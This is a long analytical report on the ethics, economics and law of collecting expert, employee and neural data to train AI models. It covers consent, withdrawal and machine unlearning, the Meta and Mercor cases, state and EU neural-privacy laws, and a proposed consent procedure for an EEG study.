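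| How long they can use it | In ten years, her lessons could train models that do far more than today's |
| Whether she can withdraw | She needs to know the date after which deleting her files won't change the model |
| Whether the model will compete with her | It could take some of her pupils, or lower what parents will pay |

Nobody can answer the last question with certainty, but a developer knows whether it is building a tutoring product and could tell her. It could also name the client privately, or describe the client well enough for her to spot a conflict of interest.

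Secrecy also makes good judgement harder. A tutor can't choose between a blunt reply and a gentle one without knowing who will read it. One former online tutor in Dzieza's investigation was marking the moments when speakers started and stopped talking. He guessed that this would help a chatbot hold natural conversations, but no one had told him. A wrong guess may do little harm when the task is to mark pauses, but a tutor who is wrong about the audience could supply hundreds of careful judgements suited to the wrong readers.

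### Why it is hard to take a contribution back

The developer can delete the tutor's files and every copy of them before training starts. Deleting them after training doesn't change the model, because training has already used them to adjust the model's internal numbers. Later examples have also adjusted those numbers again.

Suppose one of these numbers starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway to the best value for that example. The best value for the tutor's example is 8, so the number moves to 4. The best value for Ben's is 2, so the number then moves to 3. Without the tutor's example, Ben's would have moved it from 0 to 1. Subtracting her change of 4 from the final 3 gives −1 instead of 1, because her example also altered the effect of Ben's. In a real model, thousands of examples may follow hers.

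The reliable remedy is to retrain without her data, starting from a version of the model saved before the developer used that data. This can be very expensive. To plan for withdrawals, a developer could divide the contributors into ten groups, train a separate model on each group's data and combine the models' answers. If she withdrew, only one model would need retraining, but each would have learned from only a tenth of the data and would probably be worse.

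Researchers are also developing machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. It is hard to check that this has worked, because a model that still produces the question "Is two fifths more than a half?" may have kept the tutor's example or learned the same question from someone else's data.

The expert's influence may also have spread to other models. A reward model trained on her choices can help train a second model, whose output can help train a third. If the developer has released a model for download, it can't recall the copies. An honest contract would therefore promise only what the developer can deliver, which is to delete the original files, leave them out of future training, and give her a clear deadline for withdrawing before the current training starts.

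### When the employer records everyone

Contractors can refuse a project, but Meta's US employees could not refuse the keystroke logging and occasional screenshots that began in April 2026. The company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told them there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop, as The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports. They also had reason to wonder whether they were training their replacements. Bosworth described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

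Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews and that it protected sensitive content, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. heise's *After protests* reports that some employees still ignored the consent request repeatedly, and others found ways to disable the software. If employees could not refuse, agreeing to the request was weak evidence of consent.

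In early June, after weeks of protest, Meta let employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026). It also said that strict controls allowed only a few engineers to access the raw data. Meta suspended the programme on 22 June because of a leak that had reportedly made employees' tax and medical information accessible across the company, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026).

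More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against the tracking. According to Business Standard, Meta has said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned, but it hasn't explained how it used the data or whether it trained any models on them. If Meta did train models on the data, suspending the programme would not undo that training.

Even an optional programme can put pressure on employees, who may worry about how a refusal will look. An employer could reduce the pressure by leaving the software off by default and not telling managers who has turned it on. These steps wouldn't protect other people whose information appears on an employee's screen. If an employee agrees to screenshots and opens a colleague's message about an illness, the data will include that message too. An automatically generated summary, OECD's *Meta's AI Employee Tracking Tool Raises EU Privacy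 Concerns* (2026), says Meta's tool was reportedly capturing data on people outside the US, which could breach European privacy law.

### Files that belong to someone else

OpenAI and Handshake have asked contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs, along with the request that led to it, according to a Wired report cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. For example, a presentation and the manager's email requesting it show how someone turned a vague request into finished work, which is difficult to reconstruct in an interview. But the contractor often has no right to share either, because employers usually own what their staff produce and a client may have supplied information in confidence.

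OpenAI provided a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help contractors remove private and confidential details. Even a very good tool would miss some. Removing 99 per cent of the confidential details from 1,000 files that contain ten each would leave 100. Removing names and figures may also not be enough, because the method itself can be confidential. A consultant could delete every client's name from a spreadsheet and still reveal how her firm sets its prices.

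Contractors may be poorly placed to make these decisions. They decide alone, may not have seen their old contract for years, and get paid for uploading. A safer process would require written permission from the file's owner, or have contractors invent a similar case. Mercor already buys some invented material. In what it calls world-building, teams of professionals act out a project at an imaginary company and produce a hundred or more emails, notes and forecasts. This avoids exposing a real client, but the teams may leave out the small problems and compromises that make real work difficult.

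Intermediaries also buy personal records. Mercor has offered contractors $100 for personal-finance documents such as spreadsheets and $100 for their Google Maps histories, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Law in Action. These records may include information about other people, such as a spouse's debts in a household budget.

Collecting so much in one place creates a risk even if every upload was legitimate. In spring 2026, Mercor confirmed a major data breach. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the breach to an attack through LiteLLM, a piece of open-source software. Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor on behalf of people affected, says in *Mercor Data Breach* that the attackers reportedly took several terabytes of data. Meta paused its work with Mercor (SC Media, *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*).

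*Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that contractors had filed at least seven class-action lawsuits against Mercor by late April. The plaintiffs say the stolen data included screenshots of contractors' computers, and some are suing over the exposure of their other employers' information as well as their own. No court has yet upheld these allegations. If they are true, software that Mercor installed to check its contractors' hours also copied the confidential work of companies that had no dealings with Mercor.

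Intermediaries take protecting their own secrets seriously. In 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale executive, alleging that the executive had taken more than 100 confidential documents to a new job at Mercor, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025).

### The dispute over displacement

The first argument for this market is that the experts are adults who choose to do the work. Many like it, and the pay can be excellent. Katya said her first project felt like a real job. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity that is highly critical of the industry, also says that workers value flexible and accessible work. If one expert refuses, the developer can probably find another.

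Critics reply that people accept bad terms when they have few alternatives. Dzieza reports that in August 2025, job postings on Handshake's site were down more than 16 per cent from a year earlier, while applications per job were up 26 per cent. By then Handshake was also offering its users work training AI, so the weak job market supplied it with recruits.

Their other argument is that these sales also harm people who never sell anything. Suppose a developer needs recordings from 100 of a town's 1,000 tutors and pays $2,000 for each, and the resulting model then costs every tutor in town $5,000 in lost income. If one tutor refuses, someone else will accept, so she loses $3,000 overall by selling and $5,000 by refusing. Selling is the sensible choice for each tutor who is asked, yet together the tutors receive $200,000 and lose $5 million, most of it from people who were never asked.

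The example leaves out the pupils. If the model gives good lessons to children whose parents couldn't afford a tutor, the total benefit may be far larger than $5 million. The model might also take over the marking and give tutors more time to teach, which could raise their income. Whether the recordings harm tutors is therefore a factual question, and there is little evidence on it.

Some people who train AI models had already lost other work to AI. The man marking pauses in conversations was an online tutor until his company replaced him with a chatbot. The writer who worked unpaid had drafted episodes of a television show until its producers turned to ChatGPT. Because both lost that work before they began training models, their cases don't show that buying expert data caused the losses. The fall in job postings on Handshake could have many causes too.

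Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that almost every company plans to slow hiring in the short term, and links this to the rush to train models on professional expertise. These plans are weak evidence of what employers will do, and even weaker evidence of their reasons. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, suggests that the demand for experts may be a reason to doubt that AI will take over their jobs. But that demand might not last. Dzieza expects each kind of work to end once models can imitate it, whereas a person needs years to develop a new expertise.

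A better test would compare wages and hiring in occupations where developers bought a lot of expert data with those in similar occupations where they bought little. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of which occupations developers have focused on. In its collection of public AI tests, five of seven legal occupations have at least one task with five or more test questions, compared with nine of 62 in education and libraries. But developers probably start with occupations that are easy to automate, which might have lost jobs anyway, so researchers would also have to compare the trends from before the buying started.

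### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy. An intermediary could answer the six questions in the table before anyone signs, and give people a few days to think. If a tutor has other work, this would help them turn down a bad project. It would have helped Katya less, because she was looking for somewhere to live and needed the money.

Limits on reuse give contributors terms they can enforce. The tutor could license her recordings to one developer for two years, for use only in tutoring models. To discover a breach, she would need the developer to record which files went into which model and to give an outside auditor access to those records. The limits would also have to cover models trained on the first model's output, or the developer could use that output to pass on what the first model learned from her recordings.

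Royalties would give contributors a share if their work turned out to be valuable. Each person's share would be hard to work out, because isolating one tutor's effect on the model is at least as hard as removing it. A simpler scheme would divide a fixed fund by hours worked. If a company with Handshake's revenue of about $1 billion a year put 5 per cent into a fund for 30,000 contributors, each would receive about $1,700 a year on average. That is about four hours' pay for a lawyer on $400 an hour, but 70 hours' pay for someone on $24.

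Collective bargaining comes closest to solving the problem of the 100 tutors. If all 1,000 negotiated together, the developer couldn't simply turn to another tutor, and they could ask for payments to everyone whose income fell. But they would have to stop the developer from buying elsewhere, which is hard when the work is online and the next tutor may be in another country. In the United States, the main law protecting collective bargaining excludes independent contractors, and contractors who agree on prices together risk breaking competition law. Confidentiality terms also make organising harder, since workers who can't name the client can't easily find others who work for it.

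Meta's employees had some advantages, because they knew who was collecting the data and could talk to one another. Their protests won the 30-minute pauses and the right to request exemptions, but it took a security failure to stop the collection.

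## Consent and privacy for bodily and neural data

A tutor who sells ratings can read them before she hands them over, but if she wears an EEG cap while rating, she can't check what the recording contains. The researchers can't fully tell her either, because that depends partly on what other people later learn to decode from it.

### What a recording contains besides the verdict

Colorado was the first US state to protect neural data by law. The findings in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) state that collecting such data "always involves involuntary disclosure of information". Good evidence supports something close to this. Error-related potentials occur automatically, and few people could control their facial expressions through three hours of reading. The tutor can spoil a whole recording, but she can't withhold only her reaction to one reply.

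A brain recording can help identify the person it came from. In *Functional Connectome Fingerprinting*, Finn and colleagues (2015) used fMRI scans of 126 people, made on two days, and tried to match each person's scans by their patterns of activity across the brain. They succeeded about 93 per cent of the time with scans of people at rest. Naming the person in an anonymous scan this way requires a second scan that is already linked to their name.

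Matching is also harder in a large archive. Suppose a program always recognises the right person but wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. If a company compares the tutor's recording with an archive of 14,000 patients that includes her, it should expect one correct match and 1.4 false ones, so only about 42 per cent of the matches would be right.

Someone without access to a study's archive may still be able to learn that a particular person took part. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) discusses membership inference, which relies on models often making smaller errors on the data they were trained on. If a model performs unusually well on a person's recording, that recording was probably in its training data. Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested this on models that estimate a person's age from a brain scan, and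 were right between 60 and just over 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. If the training data came from an epilepsy clinic, a correct inference would reveal something about the person's health.

The signal itself may reveal more. According to Hanley and colleagues, the BrainWave model needed only five labelled examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease. That result came from medical data, and recordings of someone reading tutoring replies for an afternoon may reveal much less. Decoders of feelings are weaker still, as their poor results with new people showed. Hanley and colleagues also describe projects that combine brain signals with head-camera video and skin measurements, and they project that such models might one day reconstruct what a person sees, feels or intends.

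Most of the worry about future decoders is also speculative, although the reuse of old recordings has already begun. Donoso expects neuroscientists to discover new signals that can be "retroactively unlocked" in existing brain data, and presents this as a reason to train AI on such data. The same prospect gives the tutor a reason to care how long the company keeps her recording. No decoder can recover what the electrodes failed to pick up, but she can't know today which of her reactions they did pick up.

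### Old recordings in new models

Brain foundation models are general-purpose models trained on large pools of brain recordings. The developer hides part of a recording, and the model learns to predict the missing part from what comes before and after. This means nobody has to label the recording, for example as "seizure" or "no seizure".

Hanley and colleagues point out that developers' need for labelled data once protected patients. A developer with recordings labelled for seizures could build a seizure detector and not much else, so patients who agreed to "future research" had some idea how their data might be used. Developers can now train a brain foundation model on the same recordings without labels, and others can then adapt it to almost any purpose.

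Developers have already used EEG recordings from more than 14,000 patients at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia to train several leading brain models. One developer, Emotiv, sells EEG headsets and combined the hospital's recordings with its own data. The next steps are hypothetical but technically easy. A university could use old clinical data to build a diagnostic model and release it for download, and a surveillance company could then turn that model into a product that monitors employees' stress.

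The same dispute arose in medical research when members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for diabetes research and scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry. Donors objected to the later studies even though they had given the blood for research, and Arizona State University settled the resulting lawsuits in 2010.

Pooling recordings complicates consent further because they come with different terms. Patients may have agreed only to medical research, while users of a meditation headband accepted terms that allow almost any use. Hanley and colleagues propose that developers follow the strictest terms in the pool for now. One data set marked "no commercial use" would restrict the whole model, so a company would have a strong reason to check the terms before training and leave that data set out.

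Pooled data can be biased too. EEG caps work badly with some hairstyles, so some people's recordings are noisier or are missing from the data. In one study that Hanley and colleagues cite, a program for detecting Parkinson's disease was right for 81 per cent of men but only 64 per cent of women. A general model can pass such a gap on to every product built on it. If a decoder of approval worked worse for the tutor than for her colleagues, the developer would also capture less of her judgement, and might not notice.

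It is less obvious what the people in the pool should get in return. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's highest court held that a patient had no property right in cells that doctors had removed and used to develop a commercial product. Hanley and colleagues think contributors deserve something, but they don't want individual payment to become the norm, because it could push poor people to sell data they would rather keep private. They prefer collective arrangements, such as trusts that manage the data, or cheaper access for the hospitals that supplied the data. This makes more sense for former patients than for a tutor who gives up an afternoon, because the company should pay the tutor for her time.

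Their proposed safeguards are mostly things a developer could start doing now:

- New consent forms should mention general-purpose AI training and possible commercial uses, instead of "future research".
- Developers should read the terms attached to old data, and leave the data out if nobody contemplated this kind of training, unless they obtain new permission or have a strong justification.
- Before release, they should test whether the model leaks its training data, and how well it works for different groups of people.
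- If the risks are unclear, they should offer controlled access to the model and not let people download it.

The second safeguard is hard to apply when a hospital cannot trace patients from twenty years ago but the model might help diagnose a rare disease. Hanley and colleagues leave open who should decide whether that benefit is enough.

### What the law covers

US health privacy law protects a hospital's recordings, but generally only until the hospital removes identifying details from the recordings and releases them. At least six states have added neural data to their privacy or genetic-data laws, mainly with consumer headsets in mind. The table compares these laws with rules elsewhere.

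| Law | Data covered | Consent | Gaze and inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, in force 2024 | Activity of the brain, spinal cord and other nerves, if used to identify someone | Required | Outside, unless used to identify someone |
| California, 2025 | The same activity, but not data inferred from "nonneural" information | Not required beforehand; people can limit some uses | Outside "neural data", but still personal information |
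| Montana, October 2025 | The same activity, but perhaps only at companies that handle genetic data | Often separate for each purpose and recipient | Pupil size and movement are outside |
| Connecticut, July 2026 | Brain and spinal cord only | Required | Probably outside |
| Delaware, January 2027 | Neural data, and inferences that reveal any sensitive category | Required, and the use must be necessary | Inside if they reveal, for example, a health condition |
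| Vermont, January 2028 | Brain and spinal cord only | Required, and the use must be necessary | Probably outside |
| EU data protection law | All personal data, with extra protection for health data and biometric identification | Consent or another legal basis; stricter for sensitive data | Inside |
| EU AI Act, workplace rule, 2025 | Emotions inferred from bodily or behavioural data | Consent doesn't lift the ban | Inside if the system infers emotions |
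| UNESCO recommendation, 2025 | Neural data, and other data used to infer mental states | Free and informed | Inside, but not binding |
| Chile's constitution and Emotiv ruling | Brain activity and information from it | Express consent for research use | Not settled by the ruling |

*The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) shows that the reach of state neural privacy laws depends heavily on their definitions. Colorado's law covers neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. Researchers can identify people from brain recordings, but companies rarely use them for this purpose, so the law may cover very little. Montana's legislators added neural data to a genetic privacy law but, perhaps by accident, kept its existing definition of the companies it covers. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) describes the separate consents that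 handling neural data often requires.

California's definition of neural data excludes data inferred from nonneural information. Everything people do comes from their nervous systems, so without the exclusion any measurement of a person might count as neural data, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223* (2024). The committee's examples of nonneural information are pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate. A developer who inferred the tutor's preferences from her mouse and eyes would therefore face weaker rules than one who used EEG to infer the same preferences.

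Many of these laws may not cover the tutor. Delaware's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, and most state privacy laws have a similar exclusion, with California the main exception. A study can also be too small to be covered. Vermont's law applies to companies that handle the sensitive data of at least 3,000 consumers or meet one of two other size tests, so a study of 40 tutors wouldn't bring a company under it.

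In Vermont and Delaware, consent alone isn't enough. Under Vermont's law, a company must also show that a use is "reasonably necessary" for the purpose it collected the data for. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) explains that a company with a focus-training headset generally couldn't use its customers' recordings to train another company's AI model. It's unclear under the law whether the company could use them to improve its own product, or whether it could avoid the limit by listing AI training among its purposes from the start. Delaware is stricter about sales. A company can sell sensitive data only if the customer has consented and the sale is strictly necessary for something the customer asked for.

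Congress has not passed a law on neural data. The U.S. Senate's *Management of Individuals’ Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), a bill known as the MIND Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission spend a year studying the subject and recommend rules, which might include separate consent for using neural data in computer models of the brain. The study would also cover eye tracking and facial expressions. The bill would not directly give people new rights. Another bill, the SECURE Data Act, would replace state privacy laws with a national one. It requires consent for sensitive data, but Maynard Nexsen's *The SECURE Data Act* doesn't mention neural data when it summarizes what counts as sensitive. If the bill passed without covering neural data, people in some states could lose protection. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists the SECURE Data Act as still in committee.

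The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, including gaze logs and inferred preferences. It has no special category for neural data, but recordings get extra protection if they reveal something about health or are used to identify someone. Consent must be freely given, and European regulators doubt that employees are usually free to refuse their employer.

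Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The act's introductory text lists satisfaction and amusement as emotions, so a European company that decoded its tutors' satisfaction from EEG or their faces might break the law even if every tutor had agreed. Noticing a mistake may not be an emotion, so it is less clear whether the ban covers systems that detect when a tutor has noticed one. The act also exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, which would probably protect a university experiment but not a company's routine labelling.

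UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity.

The best-known court decision comes from Chile, which amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought an Emotiv headset and sued the company over what it did with his data. Emotiv argued that it had anonymised the data it kept for research. In 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and held that research use needed separate express consent. The ruling concerned one man's recordings, so it doesn't show what a court would do about a model already trained on them.

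### Whether brain data need rules of their own

The Neurorights Foundation, the campaign group behind several of the state laws, wants legislators to regulate only neural data. Its *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) argues that data from other body sensors are much less sensitive, and that each kind has its own industry ready to oppose regulation. California's bill passed 38 to 0 in one chamber and 76 to 0 in the other, but a broader bill might have failed. The American Medical Association also opposes widening the medical definition of neural data to include inferences from other sensors, arguing that those data need different rules.

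Victory doubts that the nervous system is the right thing to regulate. An emotion inferred from a combination of heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech can be as revealing as a brain recording, or more so. Rules about brain data alone could also encourage people to believe that headsets read minds. On this view, legislators should regulate the uses and outcomes that worry them.

The experiments on approval support Victory. Mouse movements and gaze, recorded with equipment most people already own, gave useful clues to people's preferences, while the fNIRS decoder failed with new people. A law that covered only the fNIRS headband would therefore regulate only the weaker method.

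The foundation's political argument is stronger, but a Delaware law signed in September 2026 has since weakened it. The law protects neural data and also treats inferences as sensitive if they reveal any of the protected categories, such as an illness inferred from eye movements. It probably doesn't cover an inferred preference for gentle replies to children, because tutoring preferences aren't a protected category. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* describes other state proposals that would count some information derived from behaviour as neural data.

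Bloomberg Law's *Brain Data Companies Brace for Patchwork of Privacy Regulations* reports that Neurable, which makes brain-sensing products, at first had users opt in for every data point but found this too burdensome. In the same article, the head of a research non-profit objects to laws written for hypothetical uses because they add costs now. This is a fair objection to banning particular future decoders, but a poor one to deletion deadlines, which protect people without anyone having to predict what those decoders will do.

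Sensitive inferences should probably be subject to the same rules whatever the sensor, with stricter rules for raw recordings. An EEG recording might later reveal an illness that a decoded verdict of "good" can't. A face video might too, so the stricter rules should also cover video.

### A consent procedure for one EEG study

Suppose a company wants to know whether EEG helps to predict 40 tutors' verdicts on 400 replies, and might then use the decoded verdicts to train a tutoring model. It could ask for consent like this:

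1. **Make refusal cheap.** Someone who doesn't assign the tutors' work explains the study several days ahead. A tutor who refuses the cap can do the same task with buttons, at the same hourly rate, and her manager never learns which she chose.
2. **Name the purpose.** The form covers one study of whether EEG predicts verdicts on these replies. Training the tutoring model needs a second signature, and sharing the recordings with anyone else needs a third. She can sign the first and refuse the others.
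3. **Process the recording locally.** The EEG stays on a computer in the laboratory with no internet connection. Only the decoded verdicts leave it.
4. **Ban other inferences.** The company may not use the recording, or the decoder, to infer her health, identity, mood, tiredness or attention.
5. **Let her see the result.** She gets a list of the decoded verdicts and can strike out any of them without giving a reason.
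6. **Delete before training.** After 60 days the company deletes the EEG, its backups and the decoder, and someone outside the project checks. Only then does it start to train the tutoring model. Until that day she can withdraw everything.

Tutors must also be able to refuse the brain recording without losing much money. At $60 an hour, a tutor who reads 400 replies for 30 seconds each earns $200. Fitting the recording cap might take another 40 minutes, so a tutor who wears it would earn $240, with the extra $40 paying for her time. A $500 bonus for the recording would be much harder to refuse, especially for someone short of work.

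Local processing greatly reduces the amount of data the company holds. The 128-channel cap described earlier would produce about 1.5 gigabytes over those 200 minutes, while the verdicts, with a rough confidence score for each, fit into 400 bytes. The verdicts could still embarrass her if they showed that she liked a cruel joke about a pupil, so she gets to see them.

The ban on other inferences has an exception for accidental findings, since a technician cleaning up the signal might notice a pattern that looks like epilepsy. The form should ask the tutor beforehand whether she would want to know about such a finding. It should also explain that nobody will check the recording for illness, since that would be the kind of inference she hadn't agreed to.

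If tutors can strike out verdicts, the developer loses some data, and probably not at random. Tutors may remove reactions they are ashamed of, some of which were accurate. But they often wouldn't stand by those reactions, and a developer shouldn't want to train on them anyway. Checking 400 verdicts at three seconds each takes 20 minutes, so the method still requires some of the deliberate effort that EEG was supposed to save. The company should publish how many verdicts the tutors removed.

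The 60 days are a compromise. The company needs the raw EEG long enough to run the noise controls and retest the decoder on new days, and other scientists would like to keep it longer so that they can check the result. Tutors who gave the third signature could let a university hold their recordings under controlled access, with the same ban on other inferences and a fixed end date. SB 44, a 2025 proposal in the California State Senate, would have set a similar limit by requiring companies to delete neural data once they had achieved the purpose for which they collected it.

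The company will like deleting the decoder least. If the decoder works, the company will want to use it on thousands more replies, and without it each tutor would need a new calibration session. If the company wants to keep the decoder for a year, it should ask the tutor separately, after she has seen how often the decoder's predictions about her were right.
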